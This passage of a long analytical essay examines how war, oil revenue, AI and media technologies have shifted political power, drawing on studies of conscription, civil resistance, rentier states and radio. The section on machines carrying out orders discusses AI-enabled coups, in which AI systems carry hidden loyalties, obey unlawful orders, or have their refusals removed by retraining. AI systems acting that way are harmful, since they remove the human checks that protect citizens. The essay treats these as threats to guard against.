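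*q* × (*L* − 20) ≥ 0.05 × 20

The table uses a long peace in which *q* is 2%.

| Yearly loss from defeat (*L*) | Chance of war needed for a promise of money to hold | What the elites do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None is high enough | Concede nothing, since losing costs less than paying |
| 60 | 2.5% | Extend the vote, because nobody believes the promise |
| 90 | 1.4% | Pay the soldiers and keep power |

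Democracy therefore appears when the foreign threat is moderate. An extreme foreign threat helps elites stay in power, much as a permanent threat of revolt does.

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, elites honour a promise of the vote after the fighting has stopped because another war often looks likely soon after the last one, and soldiers who have been cheated will not fight in it. By the time peace feels safe, the voters are already in charge. If machines did the fighting, elites could save the 20 and would have no military reason to make either concession.

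### Does the theory fit the record?

The best statistical test is in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018), which covers 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. Countries extended the franchise to new classes of men 47 times in those years. The estimated chance of an extension was 11.9% a year in countries with conscription that were at war, 2.3% in countries with conscription that were at peace, and about 1.5% in countries without conscription, whether or not they were at war. For a country with conscription, that means about a 40% chance over a four-year war, compared with 9% over four years of peace.

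Forty-seven is a small number to divide between four situations, but the result held up under several checks, including comparisons of each country with itself. Ingesson and colleagues think it reflects a bargain over sacrifice more than fear of armed men. If fear of revolt had been the main reason, the danger would have been greatest when the troops came home. Conscription should also have led to other democratic reforms, but the researchers found no sign that it did.

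Their German example shows that such a bargain might give men little power over their government. They credit Bismarck with giving all men the vote in 1871, after the war with France, though he had already done so for the North German parliament in 1867, after a war with Austria. Neither parliament could dismiss the chancellor, so German men could not use their vote to choose who governed them, and Germany was not a democracy in the sense used here. Prussia's own elections weighted votes by the taxes people paid until 1918. Ticchi and Vindigni treat Prussia as a state that kept its mass army willing through social reform, beginning with the abolition of serfdom after Napoleon defeated it in 1806.

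The Soviet Union is harder for the model to explain. More than 30 million people served in its forces during the Second World War, and they gained no free elections. The model can partly explain this, since the Soviet leaders would have lost everything if Nazi Germany had defeated them. But the model assumes that rulers motivate soldiers with rewards, and Stalin relied heavily on punishment, with special units posted behind the front to stop retreats.

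The Chinese communists offered peasants land, and were breaking up landlords' estates while peasants fought for them in the civil war of the 1940s. By the end of 1956, most families who had received plots had been made to give them up to collective farms. The model predicts this kind of broken promise when soldiers have no vote. But it also predicts that cheated soldiers will stop fighting for the party, which kept a huge army for decades afterwards.

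Other groups served and received little in return. Over a million Black Americans were in uniform during the Second World War, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argues that theories of this kind neglect "convertibility", a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights in civilian life. Military service gives people a claim to rights, but they need organisations, allies or a free press to pursue it.

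Women's suffrage fits the theory less well than its supporters suggest. Ticchi and Vindigni see it as a return for women's work in the total wars, when they replaced men in the factories. Britain gave some women the vote in 1918, and Canada gave it to military nurses in 1917. But the British law excluded women under 30, who included many of the munitions workers. New Zealand, Finland and Norway gave women the vote before 1914. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War but gave women the vote during it or soon after. French women did the same war work as British women but did not get the vote until 1944, and Switzerland, which had a citizen army, did not give women the vote until 1971. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and reforms that enfranchised only women, but they had expected none because almost no country conscripted women.

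On balance, mass war seems to have led men to get the vote sooner in countries that were already moving towards it. It did not turn dictatorships into democracies, and many people gained the vote without such a war.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

Soldiers can also protect political rights by refusing to shoot. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that far more people will join a march than a guerrilla band. A large and varied crowd is likely to include people whom soldiers and officials know, and troops have less reason to unite against a crowd that is not attacking them. Campaigns were much more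 likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

Cause and effect are hard to separate, because people may choose peaceful protest where they already sense that the army is wavering. The advantage of nonviolent campaigns has also shrunk. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, although violent campaigns had done much worse.

Leipzig shows how refusal can work without a mutiny. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city. The government had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen there, though some of the militiamen had not turned up. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the city, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, a member of the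 national leadership, said he would call back. By the time he did, Hackenberg had pulled his forces back and most of the march was over.

Four months before Leipzig, Chinese soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing. General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops into the city, but his superiors replaced him and sent the army in anyway. A soldier who refuses orders, like a factory worker, has little leverage if someone else will do the job. Soldiers also have more leverage when the government can't call on foreign troops. Soviet tanks crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

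Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were just as likely to suffer coups as those with professional armies. French conscripts helped to defeat a revolt by their generals in Algiers in 1961, but Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973. Ordinary soldiers find it hard to act together to refuse orders, and the attitudes of the officers probably matter more.

### If machines carry out the orders

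Rulers have long looked for soldiers with no ties to the people they might have to fight. About half of the seventeenth-century Dutch army was foreign, according to research that Onorato and colleagues cite. But foreigners wanted pay, and they could go home or change sides.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. A coup has always needed many people to take part or at least stand aside, but a small group might manage without them if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. Their three main concerns are systems that obey a leader even when he breaks the law, systems with loyalties their developers have hidden, and a few people having sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's. They recommend that governments require AI in public service to follow the law, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties,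 and make sure no single group controls the best systems.

AI need not be more obedient than people. Developers could train a military system to refuse illegal orders, and the threat of execution would not deter it. Such a system might well have refused orders that the soldiers in Beijing obeyed. However, each soldier decides separately whether to obey, while thousands of machines may run copies of one model. Anyone who can retrain that model can remove the refusals from all of them at once. The protection would then depend on who controls the training and whether anyone else can inspect it.

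Speed could matter too. In Leipzig there was time for an appeal, a telephone call and second thoughts. An automated force could act before anyone understood what was happening, unless the law required people to approve each step.

Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said she did not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. She described a future in which parties use biased AI systems, run by big technology companies, to help pick their candidates. In it, nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Software has replaced the officials, judges and journalists who might once have objected.

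Qureshi raised the objection that people would surely not give up power their predecessors had fought so hard for. Hadshar answered that they might not notice in time, might be distracted by war and unemployment, or might be getting too rich to mind. She would like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's. If AI stopped improving now, she said, she would expect power to become no more concentrated than it has been at times in the past.

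Her scenario has more steps than a coup, and opponents could interrupt it at most of them. A party could choose its candidates by open primary, for instance, and a rival company could expose a biased system. But people may not realize that something has gone wrong, as they would in a coup.

Von Knebel considers the automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, and military automation a contributing factor. That seems reasonable as far as the need for large armies is concerned, since democracies already coped with a decline in that need when the draft ended. But their armies still consisted of human soldiers, who could refuse orders. No country has yet had security forces that could not refuse an order, so we have no comparable experience to reassure us.

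### Could cheap drones give power back?

Orwell accepted that a way of fighting that did not need huge industrial plants could reverse the trend towards concentrated power. Small drones look like a candidate. In Ukraine, pilots have destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at air bases far behind the front. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was nearer 20.

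Ukraine is a state with rich allies, so its experience is better evidence that drones help weak countries than that they help citizens against their own government. Myanmar is a closer test of the second claim. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies there used commercial drones to bomb army posts, and it then captured much of northern Shan State. The military government then bought many Chinese drones and jammers, so Orwell's condition that nobody has an answer to the weapon held for about a year. In 2025 the government retook several towns.

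Drones could also favour governments more as they improve. A typical attack drone in Ukraine still needs a skilled pilot, so a large drone force needs many willing people. If AI flew the drones, one person could command thousands of them, and the advantage would go to whoever could afford the most machines and the best software. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse count drone swarms among the dangers of rapid AI progress. They want democratic countries to divide the data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves. That would spread power among governments, but it would do less to protect citizens from their own governments.

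Where cheap drones do stay effective, gangs and militias can use them as easily as democrats can. Orwell similarly thought that an atom bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had built their own attack drones, which helped them break through the army's lines near Aleppo. But they won in less than two weeks mainly because Assad's badly paid soldiers abandoned their posts. Against an automated army, the rebels would have had to win with the drones alone.

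## Oil states and governments that do not need taxpayers

Rulers need money as well as workers and soldiers, and most governments get it by taxing the people they govern. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, so it needs little tax from its people. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Several oil states have been rentier states for about half a century, which makes them the closest thing we have to a test of whether governments listen to people whose taxes they don't need.

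*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) gives several reasons why it might. According to many historians, people in early modern England and France demanded representation because kings wanted to tax them, so a ruler who asks for no tax may face fewer demands. Oil also pays for subsidies and government jobs that keep people content, and it lets the state crowd out independent businesses and associations that might organise opposition. It also pays for police and soldiers to suppress those who are still discontented. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending, including housing, benefits and 60,000 new security jobs.

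The argument about taxes is the most famous, but it may not be the strongest. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy. Ross also considers an explanation based on social change rather than on what rulers want. Economic growth usually brings education and specialised jobs, which make people better at organising and harder to replace, but an oil boom can make a country rich without either. Growth from automation might do the same.

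### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested the link between oil and dictatorship in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of the economy. He accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Kuwait's fuel exports were 46% of its economy in 1995, which by this estimate would lower its score by about 1.6 points. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect.

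These results depend largely on comparing different countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways that no data capture. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to examine whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight did. Another 19 became more democratic as their resource income rose, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy, and Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

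In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that most of the world became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil state that improved a little may still have ended up less democratic than it would have been without oil. Only a comparison with countries that had no oil can show this.

They also argue that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil states. No country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918. Only four did so in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

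The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person, and major producers have more than $500.

| Period | No significant oil | Oil producers | Major producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

If the later rates held for all 22 years, a dictatorship without oil had about a 56% chance of becoming a democracy in that time, compared with 29% for an oil producer and 15% for a major producer.

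The effect also appeared when Andersen and Ross added a break around 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, but its size is uncertain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. A later study by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, finds no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy.

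The evidence suggests that oil has probably helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but it doesn't show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

### Kuwait, Norway and Alaska

Before oil, the ruler of Kuwait lived largely on customs duties and taxes on pearling, and the merchants who paid them could leave. Around 1910 several of the richest sailed to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler had to coax them back. In 1938 the leading families elected a council that tried to take control of the ruler's finances, but he closed it within six months. After oil exports began in 1946, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal, cited by Ross, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.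 The Kuwaiti government also bought land from rich families at inflated prices, and the merchants largely left politics to the ruling family.

Kuwaiti citizens now pay no income tax, get free schooling and health care, and mostly work for the state. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the work in private firms. The government therefore needs neither its citizens' taxes nor much of their labour. This is perhaps as close as any country has come to the political conditions of full automation. Its citizens live well but have limited power. They have elected a parliament since 1963, but women could not vote until 2005 and the emir chooses the prime minister. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

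Kuwait's parliament is hard to explain by oil alone. For decades it was the most powerful in the Gulf and could remove ministers, although Kuwait had as much oil money as its neighbours. The merchants' long habit of organising may have helped. Iraq also claimed the whole country in 1961, which gave the emir a good reason to seek his people's support.

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969. By then Norwegian men had been able to vote for seventy years and women for more than fifty, and the country had a capable civil service and a free press. Elected politicians therefore decided what to do with the oil money. Oil companies pay 78% of their profits in tax. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 it has aimed to spend only the fund's expected yearly return, which it now estimates at 3%. Norwegians still pay high taxes, including 25% on most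 things they buy. The government continues to need its taxpayers, and they have a personal interest in how it spends their money.

Alaska is less cautious. Oil companies discovered the huge Prudhoe Bay field there in 1968, less than ten years after it became a state. In 1976, a year before the pipeline opened, Alaskans voted for a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and two years later began paying every resident a yearly dividend from the fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who designed the dividend, wanted each Alaskan to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund. He later regretted abolishing the income tax, because people who pay nothing towards the budget have less reason to care about waste.

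His plan for the dividend worked fairly well. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But the amendment protects only the money in the fund. After oil prices fell, a later governor, Bill Walker, halved the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Dividends have since ranged from about $1,000 to more than $3,000. Voters could punish politicians for the cuts, and the next governor won office promising to restore the full payment.

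Alaska could hardly have become a dictatorship, because the federal constitution protects its elections. Oil may have weakened its democracy in smaller ways. In a 2008 study of 73 years of data, Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found that politics was less competitive in American states that depended more on natural resources.

In each case, the people who already had political power decided how to use the money. Norwegians and Alaskans could vote before the oil came, whereas in Kuwait a few rich families had leverage and the government could buy them off. Three cases are too few to show that institutions alone explain the different outcomes. Norway was also prosperous, had other industries, and has only about five and a half million people to share the oil.

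### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could do to most countries what oil has done to rentier states. They think highly general AI will resemble oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it will take enormous capital to develop and a few companies and governments will control it. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make people more productive, and technology companies offer free meals because they compete for skilled staff. If AI did the work, these investments in people would no longer bring a return.

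Taxes on wages give a government a financial reason to fund schools. Suppose educating a child costs the state 10 and raises the child's lifetime wages by 50. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets 15 back. If automation cuts the wage gain by nine-tenths, to 5, the state gets back only 1.5. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for them.

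The whole budget would change too. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains that wages rose in the industrial age because labour was scarce, and that labour would no longer be scarce if people could build machines to do the same work. In the example below, the economy doubles in size but wages fall by two-thirds. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15% throughout.

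| | Before automation | After, with all profits taxed | After, with half of profits moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 60 | 270 | 135 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 330 | 195 |
| Share from wages | 75% | 18% | 31% |

If the government can tax all the profits, it has more money than before and hardly needs its workers. If companies move half of their profits abroad, it has less money than before, although the economy is twice as big. It might then be unable to afford to support people who have lost their jobs, even if it wants to. In both cases the companies gain leverage, because they supply most of the revenue and may be able to leave.

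Raising the tax on wages would not solve the problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a new tax on AI, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of the economy that a government can collect by taxing labour:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much people cut their taxable work when taxes rise. In the example, *α* rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of the economy to less than 10%.

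Irwin and colleagues also use the comparison with oil, and claim that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about the two Gulf states, which provide their citizens with free health care and education and many government jobs, though many of the foreigners who work there are poor. The usual problem for Gulf citizens is that they have little say over who governs them. Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, but it became much worse when the economy collapsed in the 2010s, after the country had lived on oil for decades.

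Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that complicates their own argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earn similar amounts from resources per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. Neither ruler needed healthy taxpayers. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare, and Oman was fighting a serious rebellion when its sultan took power.

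So a lack of revenue from ordinary people does not lead to neglect if rulers still have some reason to fear them. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could withdraw this kind of generosity later, and that AI would help governments detect and suppress revolts. That worry is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend much less on taxes and more on repression.

### How closely AI resembles oil

Oil stays where it is, so a government can tax it heavily without driving it away. AI companies can license their software from a country with low taxes and choose where to build their next data centre. This makes AI a less dependable source of government income than oil, and gives AI companies more bargaining power than oil companies have had since the 1970s.

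Another difference is that private companies own the leading AI systems and keep most of what they earn, so the industry looks more like oil before the nationalisations than after them. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only when governments took the profits. They also cite Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who argue that oil is harmful only where the state dominates the industry. If governments owned AI or taxed it heavily, the money might pay for everyone's living costs in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it might remove the government's last reason to bargain with the public. If the profits stayed in private hands, a few owners could use them to buy political influence.

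Oil states sell their oil mostly to foreigners, so their rulers can grow rich even if their own people are poor. But many of the customers AI companies need depend on wages that automation threatens. Drago and Laine respond that companies and governments could trade energy, land, machines and computing power among themselves, with little need for ordinary consumers. That might be possible under full automation, but it would be hard to sustain while most companies still sell to the public.

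AI also depends on electricity and on chips, whose supply chain runs through several countries. A ruler who controls an oil field needs foreign buyers and some foreign expertise, but a ruler who relied on AI for revenue would need a continuing supply of advanced chips, which other governments can cut off. Most countries have no leading AI company. They could lose the taxes their workers pay without getting any of the profits from AI, which would put them in the position of an oil importer rather than Saudi Arabia.

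Some of the differences between oil and AI make AI more worrying. Oil runs out and its price rises and falls, so oil states have reason to develop other industries, but Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving. An oil state also needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI might eventually replace those people as well.

The best reason for optimism is that many countries would face this change as established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong was unconvinced by the contrast *The Intelligence Curse* draws between Norway and Congo, because the two countries differ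 in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job yet pose no danger of its own.

Venezuela is a warning against relying on elections alone to protect democracy. It became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for forty years while living largely on oil. Hugo Chávez then won the presidency in a fair election in 1998, and he and his successor used control of the state oil company to reward supporters and weaken opponents. Every oil democracy so far has still needed its citizens' work, so even Norway's success is limited evidence about how democracy would fare under full automation.

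### Taxing AI while voters still can

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. They propose a token tax, named after the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and at a tax rate of 10%, a customer's $1 bill would generate 10 cents of tax. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its computers. Small AI companies would be exempt.

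The difficult part is checking how many tokens a company has really sold. The paper proposes three stages of audit.

1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own records and checks the AI company's figures without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the auditor charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. This borrows from Norway, which taxes oil at an official "norm price" so that companies cannot cut their tax by selling cheaply to their own subsidiaries.
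3. If neither method works, the company has to let outside auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues admit that only the third method would work at present, and companies would resist it most because it exposes their trade secrets. A company that runs a free model on its own computers would escape the tax unless governments kept track of advanced chips. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, and that the tax begin only once AI is producing very large profits.

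A more serious problem is that, to avoid discouraging investment, the proposal exempts AI that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its accountants with AI bought from another business would therefore pay no tax on it. The tax would fall on people who buy AI for their own use and miss much of the automation that reduces the total paid in wages. The paper objects to taxing computing operations because more efficient models would be taxed less for the same work. But its own tax, a percentage of the price, has a similar weakness, because revenue could fall if competition passes the savings on to customers.

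A tax on what people buy gives the government some reason to keep them prosperous, because it collects more when they have money to spend. But if most people lived on government payments, the tax would only recover part of what the government had paid out, and that reason would largely disappear.

How governments spend the revenue may therefore matter as much as how they raise it. For oil states, the development researcher Todd Moss has proposed giving the money directly to citizens and then taxing some of it back, so that they notice what the government takes. Governments could do the same with revenue from an AI tax. This would not restore the leverage citizens have when a government needs them, since the government could keep the money. But every voter would notice a missing payment, and Alaska's experience suggests that many would base their vote on it. Alaska also shows that, to protect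 the payment, voters would have to write it into the constitution, and not just the fund behind it.

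## Printing, radio and the internet

Voters can punish a government for cutting a payment only if they hear about it and blame the right people. Anyone who influences what they hear has some power over them, even in a fair election. That may be why public arguments about AI and democracy so often turn to earlier changes in communication. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), for example, compared the early printers with bloggers and 24-hour news channels, and suggested that competition for attention may have been driving the political chaos at the time.

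### The press and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. One of their best customers was the Catholic Church, which ordered service books, papal decrees and indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. According to *Print and the Reformation*, a 2017 article, early printers produced too many copies of the same few texts and ran out of money, and the survivors depended even more on Church and state. In 1500 the Church had little reason to see printing as a threat.

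Martin Luther attacked indulgences in 1517, and his writings sold over 300,000 copies in the next three years. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, and literate people read pamphlets aloud to those who could not read. Because transport was expensive and there was no copyright, pamphlets spread mainly when printers in other cities copied them. A city with its own press therefore had better access to Luther's ideas.

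Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that having a printing press by 1500 made a city more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600. This estimate accounts for the fact that printers had settled in large towns and near bishops, where the Church was strong, and for other differences between cities. Without these adjustments, cities with a press appear less likely to have turned Protestant. Rubin found no clear effect in 1530, when the press should have mattered most.

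Rubin suspected that the effect was hidden by something he could not measure, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. He therefore compared cities by their distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby towns were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to religion. If those towns also turned Protestant more often, the press is the likely reason. Rubin accounted separately for the distance to Wittenberg, where Luther preached, and to Zürich, where the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached.

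| Year | Effect of an early press on the chance of being Protestant | The same, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | Up 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | Up 9.4 points | Up 43.6 points |
| 1600 | Up 11.0 points | Up 28.7 points |

The large gap between the two columns is a reason for caution. The higher estimates are right only if being close to Mainz affected a city's religion through printing alone, and no test can fully establish that. When Rubin tried another statistical method, the results were weaker and the effect in 1600 disappeared. The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (2014) nevertheless puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. The evidence that presses helped the Reformation is fairly good, but how much they helped is much less certain.

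Competition among printers also helped to determine what they printed, according to *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019). The London School of Economics (LSE) says the research draws on 114,483 books and pamphlets. An earlier paper by Dittmar and Seabold, *Media, markets and institutional change*, reports that cities where more firms competed in 1517 printed more Protestant material and were more likely to write the Reformation into law. A lively, open-minded city might attract both printers and Protestants, so the two economists also studied the effects of printers' deaths, which changed the competition for reasons unrelated to religion.

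Competition had the strongest effect in cities with the least independence from feudal lords. One plausible explanation is that a printer without rivals could live on official orders and had no wish to offend anyone, while a printer with several rivals needed to print things that would sell.

*The reformation and the book* questions whether the German pattern holds for other parts of Europe. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that the Reformation also changed printing, doing much to promote books in the languages people spoke.

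### Who gained power, and when

The Reformation moved power mostly between people who already had some. City councils and princes brought in Protestant preachers, ended the privileges of the clergy and often confiscated the Church's wealth. In the trading cities of northern Germany, well-off citizens with little say in government used reform to challenge their cities' rulers.

German peasants gained much less. When they rebelled in 1524 and 1525, they printed thousands of copies of their demands, which included the right to choose their own pastors and an end to serfdom. The lords' armies killed tens of thousands of peasants. Printing helped the rebels agree on what they wanted, but it gave them no power against professional soldiers.

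Printing took far longer to affect who governed. Royal censorship collapsed in England in the early 1640s, and by 1647 a movement called the Levellers was using pamphlets to demand the vote for most men, but it failed. In 1750, three centuries after Gutenberg, hereditary monarchs still ruled most of Europe, and many of them controlled what their subjects could print. By the time voting rights became widespread, factories and mass armies had also appeared, so historians cannot easily tell how much printing contributed. Large democracies probably needed printing because their citizens could not all meet in one place, but many countries had presses for centuries without becoming democratic.

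The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that kept out the printing press. Many accounts say that sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, but the historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the evidence for these bans is thin. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, but the first Muslim to run a press there, Ibrahim Müteferrika, did not get the sultan's permission until 1727, and he was not allowed to print religious works.

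Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin attribute the delay to the sultans' reliance on religious scholars, who told the people to obey and whose authority depended on controlling religious knowledge. Weak demand for printed books may also have played a part. Either way, a technology can be used in neighbouring countries for more than two centuries without spreading. Earlier printing might not have made Ottoman government more open, since it had not done so in most of Europe.

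### The same radio, with opposite messages

Interwar Germany provides better evidence than the Reformation because the same transmitters carried opposite political messages within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the history of German radio into three periods.

Until 1929, German stations broadcast concerts, lectures and weather reports, with very little politics. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, then began to use radio to defend itself, and it kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. They appeared only four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933. Hitler became chancellor the next day and took control of radio. In the five-week campaign for the March election, Nazi politicians appeared 28 times, and Hitler spoke in 16 of those broadcasts.

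The researchers calculated the strength of the radio signal in each of 958 districts at every election. Comparing districts at a single election would have shown little about radio's effect, because those with good reception were also richer and more urban. But the Nazis gained less ground in districts with good reception while the republic controlled radio, and more ground in such districts once they controlled it themselves. Differences that existed both before and after Hitler took office, such as wealth and urbanization, could not have produced both results.

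| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Something else could still have changed in those places at the same time. In early 1933, for example, the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. If this intimidation was worst in the cities, where reception was good, some of its effect could be mistaken for an effect of radio. But intimidation in 1933 would not explain the result for 1930, and Adena and colleagues found that radio had no effect on political outcomes before it carried political news.

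Radio helped the Nazis mainly after Hitler had come to power. Their vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 with hardly any help from radio, and Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among conservative politicians. Radio accounted for about a quarter of the Nazis' gains between November 1932 and March 1933, and it later helped them recruit party members.

In the second half of 1932, Hitler's predecessors put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler therefore took over a network that a single ministry could already direct.

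Even with a monopoly of radio, the Nazis could not persuade everyone. In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, better reception of Nazi broadcasts led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. The researchers identified these towns partly by whether their inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death. In towns with a sizable Jewish community and no such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

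### Why the internet did not undo autocracy

In March 2000, President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Many politicians and commentators at the time shared his confidence. They reasoned that autocrats depend on controlling information, which nobody could do on the internet, so autocracies would weaken as people went online. The argument was more convincing because communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe only a decade earlier.

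More than 25 years later, the Chinese Communist Party is still in power and most of the world's people live under autocracy. The forecasters' main mistake was to assume that rulers would not adapt. China routed foreign traffic through a few gateways that it could filter, and held internet companies responsible for what their users posted.

The censors also did not need complete control. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared the Chinese social media posts that censors deleted with those they left up. The censors tolerated a surprising amount of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. They seem to have worried less about what people knew than about whether people could act on it together, which gives people leverage.

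The forecasters also overestimated how keen people would be to look for forbidden news. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship, but access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a while, those students kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government.

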